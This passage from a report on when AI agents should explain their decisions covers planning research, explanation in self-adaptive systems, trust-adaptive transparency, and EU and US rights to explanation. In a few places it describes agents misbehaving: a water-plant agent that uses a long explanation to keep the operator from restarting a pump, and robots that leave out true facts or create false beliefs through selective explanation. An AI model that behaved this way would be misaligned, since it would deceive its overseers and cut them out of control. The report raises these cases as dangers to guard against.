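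Sending a person only the verdicts a model was less confident in would have worked for some of the models in the restaurant study, whose confidence dropped by about 14 to 16 points out of 100 when they wrongly rejected good work. It would have failed for the strictest model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, which rejected 96% of the correct recommendations when it saw the most elaborate trace without restaurant names. Its average confidence was 94.4 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

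## Calculating whether to explain

A designer can fix rules in advance, such as sending a person only the verdicts that a model was unsure of, speaking up when an action breaks the person's expectations, or asking before a step that nobody can undo. An agent could instead calculate in each situation whether an explanation is worth its cost, and could even choose a different action because it needs less explaining. The net-value sum for purchase orders can't guide that choice, because it takes the action as given and considers one explanation at a time.

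Researchers have built such calculations into planning programs, models of a system and its operator, and controllers that estimate how much a person trusts a machine. All of them require numbers about people, some of which are guesses.

### Two models of one task

A planning program works from a model of its task, which lists the starting facts, the goal, and what each available action requires, changes and costs. The best plan in a model is the one that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. As the kitchen example showed, the robot and the person watching it can have different models.

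Sreedharan, Chakraborti and colleagues (2019), in *Expectation-Aware Planning*, describe two ways to handle a difference between them. Explicable planning leaves the person's model alone and looks for a plan that makes sense in it. In the most basic version, the robot takes the cheapest plan that works in both models. Model reconciliation keeps the robot's best plan and corrects the person's model, as in the kitchen. The explanation is the set of corrections E that solves this problem:

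minimise C_E(E) such that π is a best plan in M_H + E

Here π is the robot's plan, M_H is the person's model, M_H + E is that model after the corrections E, and C_E(E) is the cost of communicating them. A correction can add or remove a starting fact, a part of the goal, or a requirement or effect of an action. The kitchen robot's sentence about full hands added a requirement to one action.

How explicable a plan is depends on the measure. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) compares the plan's cost in the person's model with the cost of the plan the person expected. On that measure, the kitchen robot's six-step plan is one step worse than the five-step plan the person expected. The seven-step plan, which starts at the table as expected but puts the cups down to open the door, is two steps worse. Yet someone who sees only the first step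 would find the seven-step plan less surprising than the six-step one. The paper also allows other measures, such as how similar the robot's plan is to the expected one.

Either method can require several extra actions or messages. The 2017 paper describes a Mars rover whose latest update lets it carry all its samples at once. A Martian who has spied on the old version believes the rover must collect and report soil and rock samples before it can take a photograph. The rover can take the photograph in one action, but a plan that matches the Martian's expectations has six. Correcting the Martian's beliefs can take up to six messages, depending on the task.

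### Choosing the plan and the explanation together

Balanced planning combines the two methods. The robot searches over pairs, each made up of a plan and a set of corrections, and takes the pair with the lowest combined cost. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, a book on this line of research, write that cost as

C(⟨E, π⟩) = α·C(π) + β·C(E) + γ·C_IE(π, M_h^R + E)

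- C(π) is the cost of carrying out the plan.
- C(E) is the cost of communicating the explanation. Ideally it covers both the robot's effort to deliver it and the person's effort to understand it.
- C_IE is a penalty for whatever still seems odd about the plan after the explanation. M_h^R is the book's symbol for the person's model of the robot, so M_h^R + E is that model once the person has taken in the corrections.
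- α, β and γ are weights that put the three costs on one scale.

The book also describes two stricter versions. The first allows only plans that are the best in the person's corrected model, so the penalty is zero and the robot minimises α·C(π) + β·C(E). The second also requires the plan to be the best in the robot's own model, so the robot minimises only the cost of the explanation. The second version suits a robot whose detours have a much higher cost than its explanations.

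The same approach can serve purposes other than avoiding surprise. To help an observer recognise its goal early, a robot can take a longer path that makes the goal obvious, or it can state the goal. If the observer knows the goal but not the route, the robot can commit to part of the plan, for example by saying it will pass one point before another whichever route it takes.

### A rescue robot and its commander

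*Expectation-Aware Planning* works through a rescue in a damaged building. A robot has to get from point P1 to point P17 while a commander outside follows it on a map from before the disaster. The two models differ in three places:

- The commander believes that the passage from P16 to P17 is open, and expects the robot to use it. It is blocked.
- The commander believes that fire has blocked the passage from P2 to P3. It is clear.
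- The commander believes that a door at P8 is locked. It is unlocked.

The robot and the commander both know about some rubble between P5 and P6 that the robot could clear. Most actions cost 10, going through the door costs 20, and clearing the rubble costs 50. This example uses the first of the two stricter versions, so the robot has to choose a plan that the commander will consider best after receiving any explanations.

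The route through P2 and P3 takes eight moves and costs 80. To make it look best, the robot has to send two messages, one saying that P2 to P3 is clear and one that P16 to P17 is blocked. The route through the door costs 100, counting the move from P14 to P18 that the published plan leaves out. It needs only the message about P16 to P17, because the commander sees the robot open the door and learns that it was unlocked.

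| Route | Cost of travel | Messages | Total if a message costs 1 | Total if a message costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through P2 and P3 | 80 | 2 | 82 | 280 |
| Through the door at P8 | 100 | 1 | 101 | 200 |

The planner therefore sends the robot through P2 and P3 when a message costs less than 20, the cost of two moves, and through the door when a message costs more. At 20, the two totals are equal.

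The costs of 1 and 100 were chosen to show how the plan changes, not measured, but a designer could estimate a realistic figure. Suppose a move takes ten seconds and a second of the commander's time is worth the same as a second of the robot's. A message that takes five seconds to read then costs 5, so the robot should take the short route and explain. If the commander is directing a whole rescue and each second of their time is worth ten times as much, the message costs 50 and the robot should take the door.

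The saving on the door route depends on the commander watching. If the robot has to present its plan before it sets off, the commander hasn't seen the door open and needs a second message, which brings the total cost to 300 when each message has a cost of 100. The rubble route needs only the message about P16 to P17, so it would probably then have the lowest total cost.

Sreedharan and his co-authors then replace the requirement that the plan look best to the commander with a penalty for plans that don't. With the cost of a message still at 100, the robot takes the door and says nothing, because the penalty is smaller than that cost. The commander is left to wonder why it didn't use the passage from P16 to P17.

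#### What the silence leaves out

The penalty covers only the commander's puzzlement about this plan. A commander who never hears that P16 to P17 is blocked may send a rescue team that way ten minutes later. A robot that also counted how the fact would help the commander's other decisions might well send the message, even at a cost of 100.

The door route has a similar problem when the robot does send its one message. The commander now believes that the robot has taken the best route available, but on the robot's map the best route is through P2 and P3, which the commander still believes is on fire. The explanation is true and the plan looks right, but the explanation gives the commander a false belief about the building.

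Balanced planning also assumes that the robot is right. Every correction moves the person's model towards the robot's, and the objective contains no term for the chance that the robot is wrong. If a faulty sensor reports that P2 to P3 is clear when it is blocked, the robot's message removes the commander's correct objection. Assuming the robot is right sets p to zero in the earlier sum, so an explanation is worth giving only to settle doubts, not to catch errors. Sending a camera image of the passage with the message would let the commander check the claim, and a planner could treat the message with the image as a separate explanation with a higher cost.

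The 2024 book acknowledges that a robot could use the same model of a person's beliefs to deceive them, and devotes a chapter to deception. *Expectation-Aware Planning* rules out lies by requiring each correction to agree with the robot's own model, but the robot can still leave out true facts that are costly to communicate.

#### Time to work it out

Planning with two models also takes computing time. The method in the 2017 paper searches through possible versions of the person's model and solves a new planning problem for each. On one Mars rover problem, it took about two seconds when the models differed in two places and almost 18 minutes when they differed in ten. On one robot bartender problem, the time rose from 19 seconds to 93 minutes.

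The 2019 paper turns the whole problem into one ordinary planning task in which sending a message is an action like any other. That method solved 39 of 75 test problems within the time limit, compared with 22 for an approximate version of the older search. A rescue robot can't stop for half an hour to decide whether to speak, so for now an agent would have time for these calculations on small problems or before a mission starts.

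### What people did with balanced plans

The 2017 paper tested balanced plans on 27 people who played the commander. Each saw 12 maps, each with a plan drawn on it, knew that the robot's map might differ, and had to say whether the plan was the best one. They earned 50 points for a right answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation.

| Plan | Average corrections in the explanation | Average cost of the plan |
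|---|---|---|
| The robot's best plan | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Balanced plan | 1 | 8.5 |
| Explicable plan | none | 16 |

By these averages, the balanced plan has the lowest combined cost if one correction counts as between about 2 and 7.5 units of plan cost. If a correction counts for less, the robot should take its best plan and explain. If it counts for more, the robot should do what the person expects, even though the plan cost is nearly three times as high. The limits of this range are uncertain because the averages come from different sets of maps, including only 25 cases with balanced plans and 40 with explicable ones.

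Participants asked for explanations about as often with balanced plans as with the robot's best plans, because both looked wrong on their maps. The balanced plans only shortened the explanations. Participants asked less often about explicable plans, though still about a third of the time.

Chakraborti and colleagues attribute this last result to the game, which encouraged caution, and to the difficulty of judging routes. The scoring supports this. A wrong answer scored 70 points less than a right one, so giving up 5 points for an explanation was worthwhile for anyone who thought they had more than about a 7% chance of being wrong. Someone could easily have that much doubt about a plan that looks perfect on an old map. The explicable plan meets the person's expectations, but it doesn't show them whether those expectations are out of date.

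The participants also seemed to fall into two groups, those who often asked for explanations and those who seldom did. A single setting would then suit hardly anybody, and the 2017 paper suggests learning the trade-off for each person from their requests.

### Where the person's model comes from

In the rescue, the robot can estimate the commander's beliefs reliably because both started from the same map, so the robot only has to track what it has found since. *Expectation-Aware Planning* goes further and assumes that the robot knows everything the observer believes, and that the observer is never unsure of any fact.

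Underestimating or overestimating what the commander knows can both cause problems for the robot. If the commander has already heard by radio that P16 to P17 is blocked, the robot's message about it is wasted. If the robot wrongly assumes the commander knows P2 to P3 is clear, it will leave that message out. The commander then sees the robot heading for what the map shows as a fire, and may order it back. The second mistake is likely to be worse, because the plan depends on the commander accepting it.

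Few agents share a starting map with their users, so the 2024 book suggests several substitutes. A designer can collect data on which steps of a plan people find understandable after different messages, and train a program to predict this. The robot then picks the least burdensome set of messages after which the program predicts that people will find every step understandable. This works only if the eventual user resembles the people in the data.

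The robot can also assume that the person's model is the same as its own but with some details missing. If the person asks "why this plan and not that one?", the robot reveals the fewest missing details that show why the alternative fails. This keeps the explanation short for someone who isn't an expert. If the person holds false beliefs, the method can still rule out their alternative. But they may also think that some steps in the robot's own plan are impossible, and the robot has to answer those objections separately.

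In the 2017 paper, the designer sets the weights α, β and γ. Garlan's slides describe a way to find weights for a robot's other goals, such as speed and safety. Each person affected compares the goals two at a time, and a program checks the answers for consistency and turns them into weights. If people disagree, the program suggests who would have to give way, and on what, to reach an agreement. The same procedure could set the weights for explanations, although people may find it harder to compare a minute of robot travel with a moment of confusion.

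### Explaining as one action among several

Balanced planning assumes that the outcome of each action is certain and that the person believes whatever they hear. Another group of researchers drops both assumptions in its work on self-adaptive systems, which are software that changes its own set-up as conditions change, while a human operator supervises it or does part of the work. In *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) describe an explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its cost. The costs they list are a delay to the action and the possibility that the operator will make a bad judgement.

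A probabilistic model checker can calculate whether an agent should explain its behaviour. This program takes a model of a system as a set of states, with a probability for each possible move from one state to another. It can calculate how likely the system is to reach a good state, or how much it can expect to gain on the way. Where the system has a choice, the program finds the strategy that gives the highest expected result. Explaining is one of the choices in the model, and the agent explains when the best strategy includes it.

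#### A news website under attack

*Reasoning about When to Provide Explanation for Human-in-the-loop Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a news website that may be under a denial-of-service attack, in which someone floods a site with requests until it stops responding. Some remedies need a human operator because they involve physical changes that software can't make. An explanation should help the operator make these changes well, but the site may be failing while they read it.

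In an example with invented numbers, traffic to a site starts to climb, and there is a 30% chance that an attack is beginning. If it is, the operator has to connect a spare server, and doing so saves $1,000. The operator succeeds 60% of the time without an explanation and 85% of the time with one, which takes two minutes to read. Each minute of the operator's time before an attack costs $20 in other work, and each minute of delay during an attack costs $200.

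| When the system explains | Calculation | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.3 × 0.60 × $1,000 | $180 |
| Once the attack has started | 0.3 × (0.85 × $1,000 − 2 × $200) | $135 |
| As soon as traffic climbs | 0.3 × 0.85 × $1,000 − 2 × $20 | $215 |

An agent that considered each moment separately might never explain. When traffic first climbs, the operator has nothing to fix. By the time there is a problem, an explanation isn't worth the time it takes. The best strategy is to explain early, while there is time to spare, and the agent can find it only by looking ahead.

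The result is sensitive to the numbers used for the operator. If the explanation raised the chance of success to 70% instead of 85%, explaining early would save $170, less than saying nothing would. The break-even chance of success is about 73%. Explaining early is also not worthwhile if the chance of an attack is below 16%.

In the published work, the most important number about the operator is an assumption. According to *Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins* (2022), the study of the website assumes that an explanation can improve a person's chance of succeeding at the task, but delays them while they take time to understand it. The model checker calculates exactly, but its results can't show that an explanation does no good, because the benefit is already in the model. However, in the experiments on used cars and on Koo's drivers, some explanations made people's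 decisions worse.

Garlan worked on both these papers and on the delivery-route experiment, which measured how much explanations helped people spot bad routes. Measurements like these could replace the assumption. But the people judging routes had a list of prices and were not dealing with an attack, so a website's operator might gain much less from explanations. Garlan's 2021 slides list using similar methods in cybersecurity as future work.

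#### An industrial plant, and an operator who might be wrong

*Modeling and Analysis of Explanation for Secure Industrial Control Systems* (Adepu, Li and colleagues, 2022) evaluates the framework on a realistic industrial control system. The system acts by itself, and the operator steps in only to overrule it. The model includes the possibility that the operator is wrong to do so. It determines both whether to give an explanation and what kind to give.

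Suppose a water plant's controller suspects that someone is tampering with a sensor and shuts down a pump, which the operator can restart. The controller is wrong 10% of the time. Leaving the pump off after a mistaken shutdown costs $10,000, and so does restarting it after a correct one. These figures and the operator's responses in the table are invented.

| What the operator gets | Restarts after a mistaken shutdown | Restarts after a correct shutdown | Expected loss |
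|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 5% | $1,250 |
| A one-line reason | 50% | 8% | $1,220 |
| A full explanation, with time to finish it | 80% | 4% | $560 |
| A full explanation, without time to finish it | 0% | 0% | $1,000 |

With enough time, the full explanation is clearly best. The one-line reason is hardly better than no explanation, because it leads the operator to restart the pump more often whether the shutdown was correct or mistaken, and correct shutdowns are nine times as common as mistaken ones.

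The last row shows a danger in simply minimising the expected loss. If the operator has only a few minutes and spends all of them reading, nobody restarts the pump. The expected loss is then lower than with a short message or none, so the agent would send the long explanation because reading it keeps the operator from acting. If the controller's real error rate is 15% instead of 10%, the expected loss from that choice is $1,500, compared with $1,430 for the one-line reason. The agent would have shut out the operator because it overestimated its own reliability.

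Designers can prevent this by limiting the agent's options, for example to explanations that fit the time available. They could also let the agent choose the content of an explanation but not whether the operator gets a chance to act on it.

### Estimating trust and workload

In the examples so far, the operator's chances of success are fixed. In practice they depend on the operator's state of mind, which changes during the work and which the agent can't observe directly. Kumar Akash, Neera Jain and colleagues at Purdue University built a controller for this problem, described in two papers. It adjusts transparency, the amount of information a machine shows with its advice, according to an estimate of the operator's trust and workload.

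The model is a partially observable Markov decision process. The person's trust and workload are hidden states, their behaviour gives clues to those states, and the level of transparency affects the chance of moving from one state to another. The controller estimates the probability of each state, updates its estimates after each observed behaviour, and picks the level of transparency with the best expected result.

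For example, suppose a person with high trust accepts 90% of a machine's advice and a person with low trust accepts 40%. The controller starts with a 50% chance that trust is high. If the person rejects a piece of advice, the new chance is

(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

and the controller might show more of the reasoning with its next recommendation.

Akash and colleagues estimated the probabilities in their model from an experiment in which people carried out reconnaissance missions with advice from a virtual robot. The experiment varied the robot's reliability, the transparency of its display and the presence of danger. High transparency was more likely to raise trust when trust was low, but more likely to lower it when trust was high. High transparency was always likely to increase workload.

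They then tested controllers on people doing such missions. One aimed to increase trust and reduce workload, and another also aimed for good mission performance. They concluded that raising trust isn't always beneficial, and that a controller should aim for performance on the particular task. This agrees with the earlier experiments on overreliance. A controller that aims only for high trust would show people less whenever a fuller display might make them doubt the robot, even when they should doubt it.

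These numbers about people are better than those in the planning and website examples because they come from people doing the same kind of task. But they are probabilities for a whole group, so the controller's estimates will be wrong for anyone who behaves differently. The testers who approved Anthropic's planted dangerous commands illustrate the problem, since someone who clicks "yes" without reading behaves just like someone who trusts the agent. With the figures above, and ignoring any real change in trust, five acceptances in a row raise the estimated chance of high trust from 50% to 98%. If the controller then shows less information to save effort for a person who seems content, it will withhold the most from the least attentive users.

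A controller could reduce this error by using more than one kind of clue, such as whether the person opened the explanation. It could also occasionally include a recommendation known to be wrong and see whether the person notices, though this would take time and the recommendation would have to be harmless.

### Changing the decision method or the explanation

*Explainable Human-in-the-loop Dynamic Data-Driven Digital Twins* deals with a choice that comes before whether to explain a decision, namely which model should make it. A digital twin is a software copy of a physical system, such as a warehouse, that receives live data from the system and helps to run it. The paper proposes a component that monitors the system's state and switches between decision models as that state changes. The choice of model may affect how much operators trust the decisions and how willing they are to carry them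 out, so the twin has to take these effects into account too.

A twin that switches between models could use an understandable one only where an operator has to approve the result, and a more accurate one elsewhere. The company could then lose less accuracy than if it limited the agent to a design people can understand. But the twin would need an estimate of how much each model's explanations change the operator's behaviour, which the website study had to assume.

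*Generation and evaluation of adaptive explanations based on dynamic partner-modeling* (2026) describes a system from Bielefeld University in Germany that keeps a model of the listener and uses it to choose what to say next. The paper treats explaining as a non-stationary decision process, in which the best strategy changes as the system's beliefs about the listener and the conversation change.

The rescue shows most clearly how revising beliefs differs from using a fixed set of probabilities. Suppose the robot initially believes that the commander knows the building well, and it says "P16 to P17 is blocked". The commander replies, "Which corridor is that?" A planner that assigns every message a fixed cost of 1 would carry on as before. A system that revises its beliefs would work out that short messages full of point numbers don't help this commander, and would describe the corridor instead.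 These descriptions take longer, so they have a higher cost, which might change the best route.

Such a system still needs to interpret the listener correctly. The commander might ask which corridor it is because they are tired or were interrupted, and a single misreading could lead to several minutes of unnecessary detail. The system also gets far more evidence about the listener from a dialogue than from a busy supervisor, because a person talking to it responds to each thing it says.

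The Bielefeld work is mainly about how to explain well to somebody who is already listening. The self-driving car in *When2Talk* had to decide first whether to speak, wait or stay silent. The rescue robot, in theory, changes its own plan when an explanation would be too burdensome. No system described here does all three.

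## Explanations required by law or owed to those affected

The calculations in the last section let the agent or its designer decide whether to explain. That is reasonable when the same organisation pays for the explanation and bears the losses from mistakes. But when a bank's software agent wrongly refuses a loan, the applicant bears most of the loss, so laws and moral rights sometimes require the bank to explain the decision.

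One reason to explain a decision is that people may need the explanation to contest it. Some philosophers also hold that institutions owe people reasons even when an explanation would not change the outcome.

### Contesting a decision

A credit applicant who is told only "declined" can't tell what to dispute. If the bank adds that the agent counted an $8,000 debt, an applicant who has repaid it can send the receipt. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge unfair, discriminatory or mistaken decisions if they don't know the reasons. US banks already have to state their "principal reasons" for refusing credit, according to *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*.

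Doshi-Velez and colleagues list three questions and hold that a legally useful explanation should answer at least one of them:

- What were the main factors? The agent relied mostly on the applicant's debts.
- Would changing one factor have changed the decision? Without the $8,000 debt, the agent would have approved the loan.
- Why did two similar cases end differently? A neighbour with the same income got a loan because she had never missed a payment.

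An investigator can answer these questions without reading the agent's code, so the bank keeps its trade secrets. To find out whether race affected the refusal, the investigator can submit the same application with only the race changed and see whether the result changes. This test assumes the system gives the same answer to the same input. An agent that runs on a language model may not, so the investigator might have to submit each version many times and compare the refusal rates.

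### Reasons owed whatever the outcome

Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases the right on an interest that goes beyond any single decision. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have a right when a limit on what decision-makers may do is necessary to protect an important, widely shared interest from a standing threat, and the limit comes at a tolerable cost.
2. People have such an interest in "informed self-advocacy". This is the ability to put their interests and values to those who make decisions about them, and to adjust their own conduct to the rules. It matters most in hierarchical institutions that people can't simply leave.
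3. Opaque decisions seriously threaten this interest, because nobody can follow or argue against a rule they don't know.
4. Explanations are necessary to protect it. People need to know how the rules produced the decision and what justifies the rules.
5. Providing these explanations comes at a tolerable cost.

None of the premises requires the decision to be wrong or reversible. Suppose a welfare office correctly refuses a claim because the claimant's savings are over the limit. An explanation won't get them the money, but they can apply again when their savings fall, or campaign for a higher limit. The fifth premise concerns whether society can bear the cost of explanations, not whether each one saves as much as it costs. Spending a dollar to explain the refusal would be tolerable even if the explanation saved only 12 cents.

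*No right to an explanation*, a philosophy paper, denies that such a right exists in most cases. It rejects both a right to the reasons for a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason, the idea that people in power must justify how they use it in terms citizens can accept.

One objection to Vredenburgh's fifth premise concerns decisions that have no fixed criteria. An explanation helps people to stand up for themselves only if it is true and they can check it. Both conditions are easy to meet when the criterion is a savings limit. In hiring, nobody can list in advance everything that makes a good employee, so a program has to discover it from data. A rule short enough for candidates to check would leave out some of what the program found. An employer who had to use that rule would reject more good candidates, harming the people whom the right to explanation should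 protect.

A defender of the right can reply that it doesn't require a complete account. If a candidate learns that the program gave most weight to a skills test and that they scored in the bottom fifth, they can act on that. Doshi-Velez and colleagues also suggest that regulators could require explanations only in some contexts or some proportion of the time, which would leave room for more complex reasoning in the cases that need it. But if the candidate improves their score and is turned down for a reason nobody mentioned, they have a fair complaint. The argument is therefore strongest for decisions that follow fixed rules in institutions people can't avoid, and weaker where the criteria are open-ended.

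### When legal systems demand reasons

Whatever the moral position, legal systems don't demand reasons for every serious decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues show how much the demand varies in US law:

| Decision | Does the law demand reasons? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A product design that injures someone | No | The manufacturer is liable whatever its reasons were |
| A couple's divorce | No longer, after reforms that began in California in 1969 | Privacy and autonomy |
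| Hiring, housing and jury selection | Yes, once statistics show that the results disproportionately exclude a race or gender | This discrimination is common and severe |
| A government agency's policy | Yes, in public, when the agency adopts it | Courts then usually presume that individual decisions are correct |
| A judge's criminal sentence | Yes | The defendant needs to be able to detect and challenge mistakes |
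| A jury's view of a witness | No | Jurors might otherwise favour popular verdicts, and challenges could bog down the courts |

A jury can help send someone to prison for life without giving a reason, so the seriousness of a decision doesn't by itself determine whether it must be explained. Some exemptions also make less sense for machines. The jury's exemption protects jurors from worrying about their neighbours' opinion of a verdict, and an AI system doesn't need that protection.

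"Accountability of AI Under the Law: The Role of Explanation" recommends holding AI systems, for now, to the same standard of explanation as people. Under that standard, a bank would have to explain its agent's decision whenever it would have to explain the same decision made by an employee, but a company that makes smart toasters wouldn't have to build one that explains why it stopped toasting.

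The product-design rule also suggests an alternative to explanation. If a delivery robot breaks somebody's foot, a law that makes its owner pay regardless of the reason gives the injured person most of what they need. Statistics are another alternative. They can reveal a bias that no single explanation would show, but not whether a particular refusal was wrong.

### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. When it allows such a decision, the person affected can usually ask for a human review and contest the result. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". *Explanation and the Right to Explanation* notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation.

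In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice largely settled whether people can demand an explanation of an automated decision about them. A phone company in Austria had refused someone a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the person could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Few companies would have found it worthwhile to explain such a refusal voluntarily.

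The GDPR's rules are weaker when a human takes part. If a clerk genuinely reviews the agent's recommendation before refusing a loan, the machine hasn't made the decision alone. The EU's AI Act fills some of this gap. Its main duties for explaining an AI system are as follows:

| Article | What it requires | Who gets the information | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | Anyone talking to a chatbot or similar system | 2 August 2026 |
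| 12 | Automatic logs of events | The company and investigators | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 13 | Instructions covering accuracy, limits and how to interpret the output | The organisation using the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | Human overseers who can interpret the output, override it and stop the system | The overseer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 86 | An explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The person affected | 2 August 2026, with doubts |

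Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the chatbot duty applies whatever the system's level of risk. Articles 12 to 14 cover only "high-risk" systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed these articles because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply first to uses on a list called Annex III, which includes credit scoring, hiring and policing, and later to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

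The European Commission's text of *Article 86* covers decisions that an organisation makes on the basis of an AI's output, so a clerk's approval doesn't remove the right to an explanation. The right applies only to Annex III systems, excluding those for critical infrastructure, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. A commentary from AlgoSoc therefore describes it as lingering in the GDPR's shadow.

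Article 86's starting date is uncertain in practice. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives 2 August 2026 for every provision without an exception, and Article 86 has none. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so a bank could argue that none of its systems legally counts as high-risk before then.

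The articles' requirements also don't fully match. A bank that buys its lending agent owes the applicant an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires the seller to make the system clear enough for the bank to interpret, but to describe the agent's ability to explain its output only "where applicable". Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers should be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on AI. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command even though they could refuse any command.

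#### Agents the duties miss

Most of the agents in earlier sections fall outside Article 86. An agent that orders machine parts, repairs code or compares ticket prices doesn't normally make decisions of the kind listed in Annex III. Springlex's *Article 86 Right to explanation of individual decision-making* shows that people who use an agent for private purposes don't count as deployers, the Act's word for those who use AI systems. If someone's personal agent picks a plumber from ten bids, the nine plumbers it rejects have no right under the Act to an explanation.

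Cars and aircraft fall mainly under their own safety laws, and the July amendment moved machinery into the same group. The Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, including logs and human oversight, to apply by 2 August 2028. These rules protect people by making products safer, but a driver hit by a self-driving car still has no claim to an explanation under Article 86.

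The Act also exempts high-risk systems put on the market before its rules start, unless their design later changes significantly. An agent whose underlying model changes every few months may therefore lose the exemption quickly. Older systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

The amendment does mention "agentic AI", but only in a list of codes that shows which technologies a certification body may assess.

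### Recording now and explaining on request

A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can still provide them years later if a patient sues. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that an AI system can do this only if its designers made it store the necessary data, which it may otherwise delete to save space or protect privacy. Designers therefore have to decide whether to keep the data before anyone asks for an explanation.

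Storing a record of each decision and explaining on request is usually much cheaper than explaining every decision. Suppose a bank's agent handles 100,000 applications a year, each record costs 2 cents to keep, and a clerk takes 15 minutes, at a cost of $15, to write and check an explanation. If 1% of applicants ask, the bank spends $2,000 on records and $15,000 on explanations. Explaining every decision would cost $1.5 million. Keeping no records would save the bank $17,000 but leave 1,000 people without a reliable answer.

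Missing records may also hurt the bank in court. Doshi-Velez and colleagues note that US courts can draw conclusions against a party that should have had the information, or hold it liable for unreasonable record-keeping.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires logs of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It specifies what the logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends recording inputs, outputs, times and any changes that users make.

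Such a log shows what happened but not necessarily why. To explain a refusal, the lending agent would also need to record the options it considered and the criteria it applied, as Langley and colleagues asked of any agent that explains itself.

The cost of keeping records of an agent's behaviour depends on the agent. The 119,000-token history of a typical coding session is about half a megabyte of text and costs almost nothing to store. Sensor data is bulkier, and *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* cites a proposal for a recorder in self-driving cars that could keep only the last three hours of driving. Privacy may matter more than storage. The same paper describes a 2006 EU directive that made telecoms companies keep connection records for up to two years. The Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 as a disproportionate interference with privacy.

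Logs suit investigators because they can hold far more detail than a user could absorb. After a car hits a cyclist, an investigator wants to know why each subsystem failed to slow the car, whereas the driver only needed to know, in time to brake, that the car hadn't recognised the cyclist.

A log read only after an accident can't prevent it, so d in the earlier sum is zero for that action. A statement of intent can raise d if it arrives in time. The log's benefits come later, when it helps to settle who should pay or reveals a fault that engineers can fix in other cars. A company that expects investigators to read its logs may also take more care. A log can help prevent an accident if a person or program checks it while the agent is still working, but it then serves as a monitor and has to meet the same deadlines as any other warning.

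### Specifying what an agent must explain

Laws often require an explanation without saying how detailed it should be. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* proposes choosing the level in three steps:

1. Describe the context: who will receive the explanation, what harm the system could do, what the law requires, and whether operators need explanations for their work or for safety certification.
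2. Find out which technical methods could produce an explanation.
3. Choose how much to explain about the system as a whole and about individual decisions, after weighing the costs.

The best choice is the one with the greatest social benefit minus social cost, including the applicant's losses, which the bank's own calculation leaves out. When nobody can put figures on the benefits and costs, the suggested method is to score them as low, medium or high. This settles easy cases, such as a television recommendation, but not cases where both are high. The method also assumes that an explanation should be provided only if its benefits exceed its costs, which conflicts with Vredenburgh's argument. It is therefore more useful for deciding how to meet a duty to explain than for deciding whether that duty should exist.

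Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez (2025), in *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI*, provide a way to write the result down. Their one-page form records what a system can explain, and they suggest that a bank or regulator could also use it to state what a future system must explain. For the lending agent, the requirements might look like this:

| Item on the scoresheet | Requirement | Whom it serves |
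|---|---|---|
| Access to code and developers | On request, for regulators | Investigators |
| Reliability of explanations | High, because they come from the agent's own log | Applicants and investigators |
| How the system works, and how well | Lending rules, error rates and known weak spots | The bank's overseers |
| "Why?" | The main factors in this refusal | Applicants |
| "How to be?" | A change that would have led to approval | Applicants |
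| "What if?" | The result if only the applicant's race were different | Investigators |
| Automation | Automatic answers to "Why?", manual work for the rest | The bank, which saves money |

The most valuable addition is the line on reliability, which covers whether explanations match the system's real reasons. The IEEE's draft transparency standard calls for answers to "why?" and "what if?" questions, but its example of a medical system doesn't address whether those answers are reliable in this sense. When Winikoff and colleagues assessed six systems, ChatGPT could answer many types of question about its travel recommendations, but they found no information on any steps to make its explanations reflect its real reasons. A planner for a service robot kept a dependable log, but its developers had to extract the explanations by hand.

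A bank whose agent runs on a language model would therefore struggle to meet the reliability requirement by asking the model to explain its decisions. The bank could instead compile explanations from the logged records and rules, then test each one by changing a stated reason and checking whether the decision changes.

Only the scoresheet's designers have used it so far, and only to assess existing systems. It also records whether an agent can answer "Why?" but not whether anyone understands the answer. A bank could meet every line of the table with letters that its applicants can't follow, so the requirements should include a test in which people like those applicants read a refusal and say what they would dispute.
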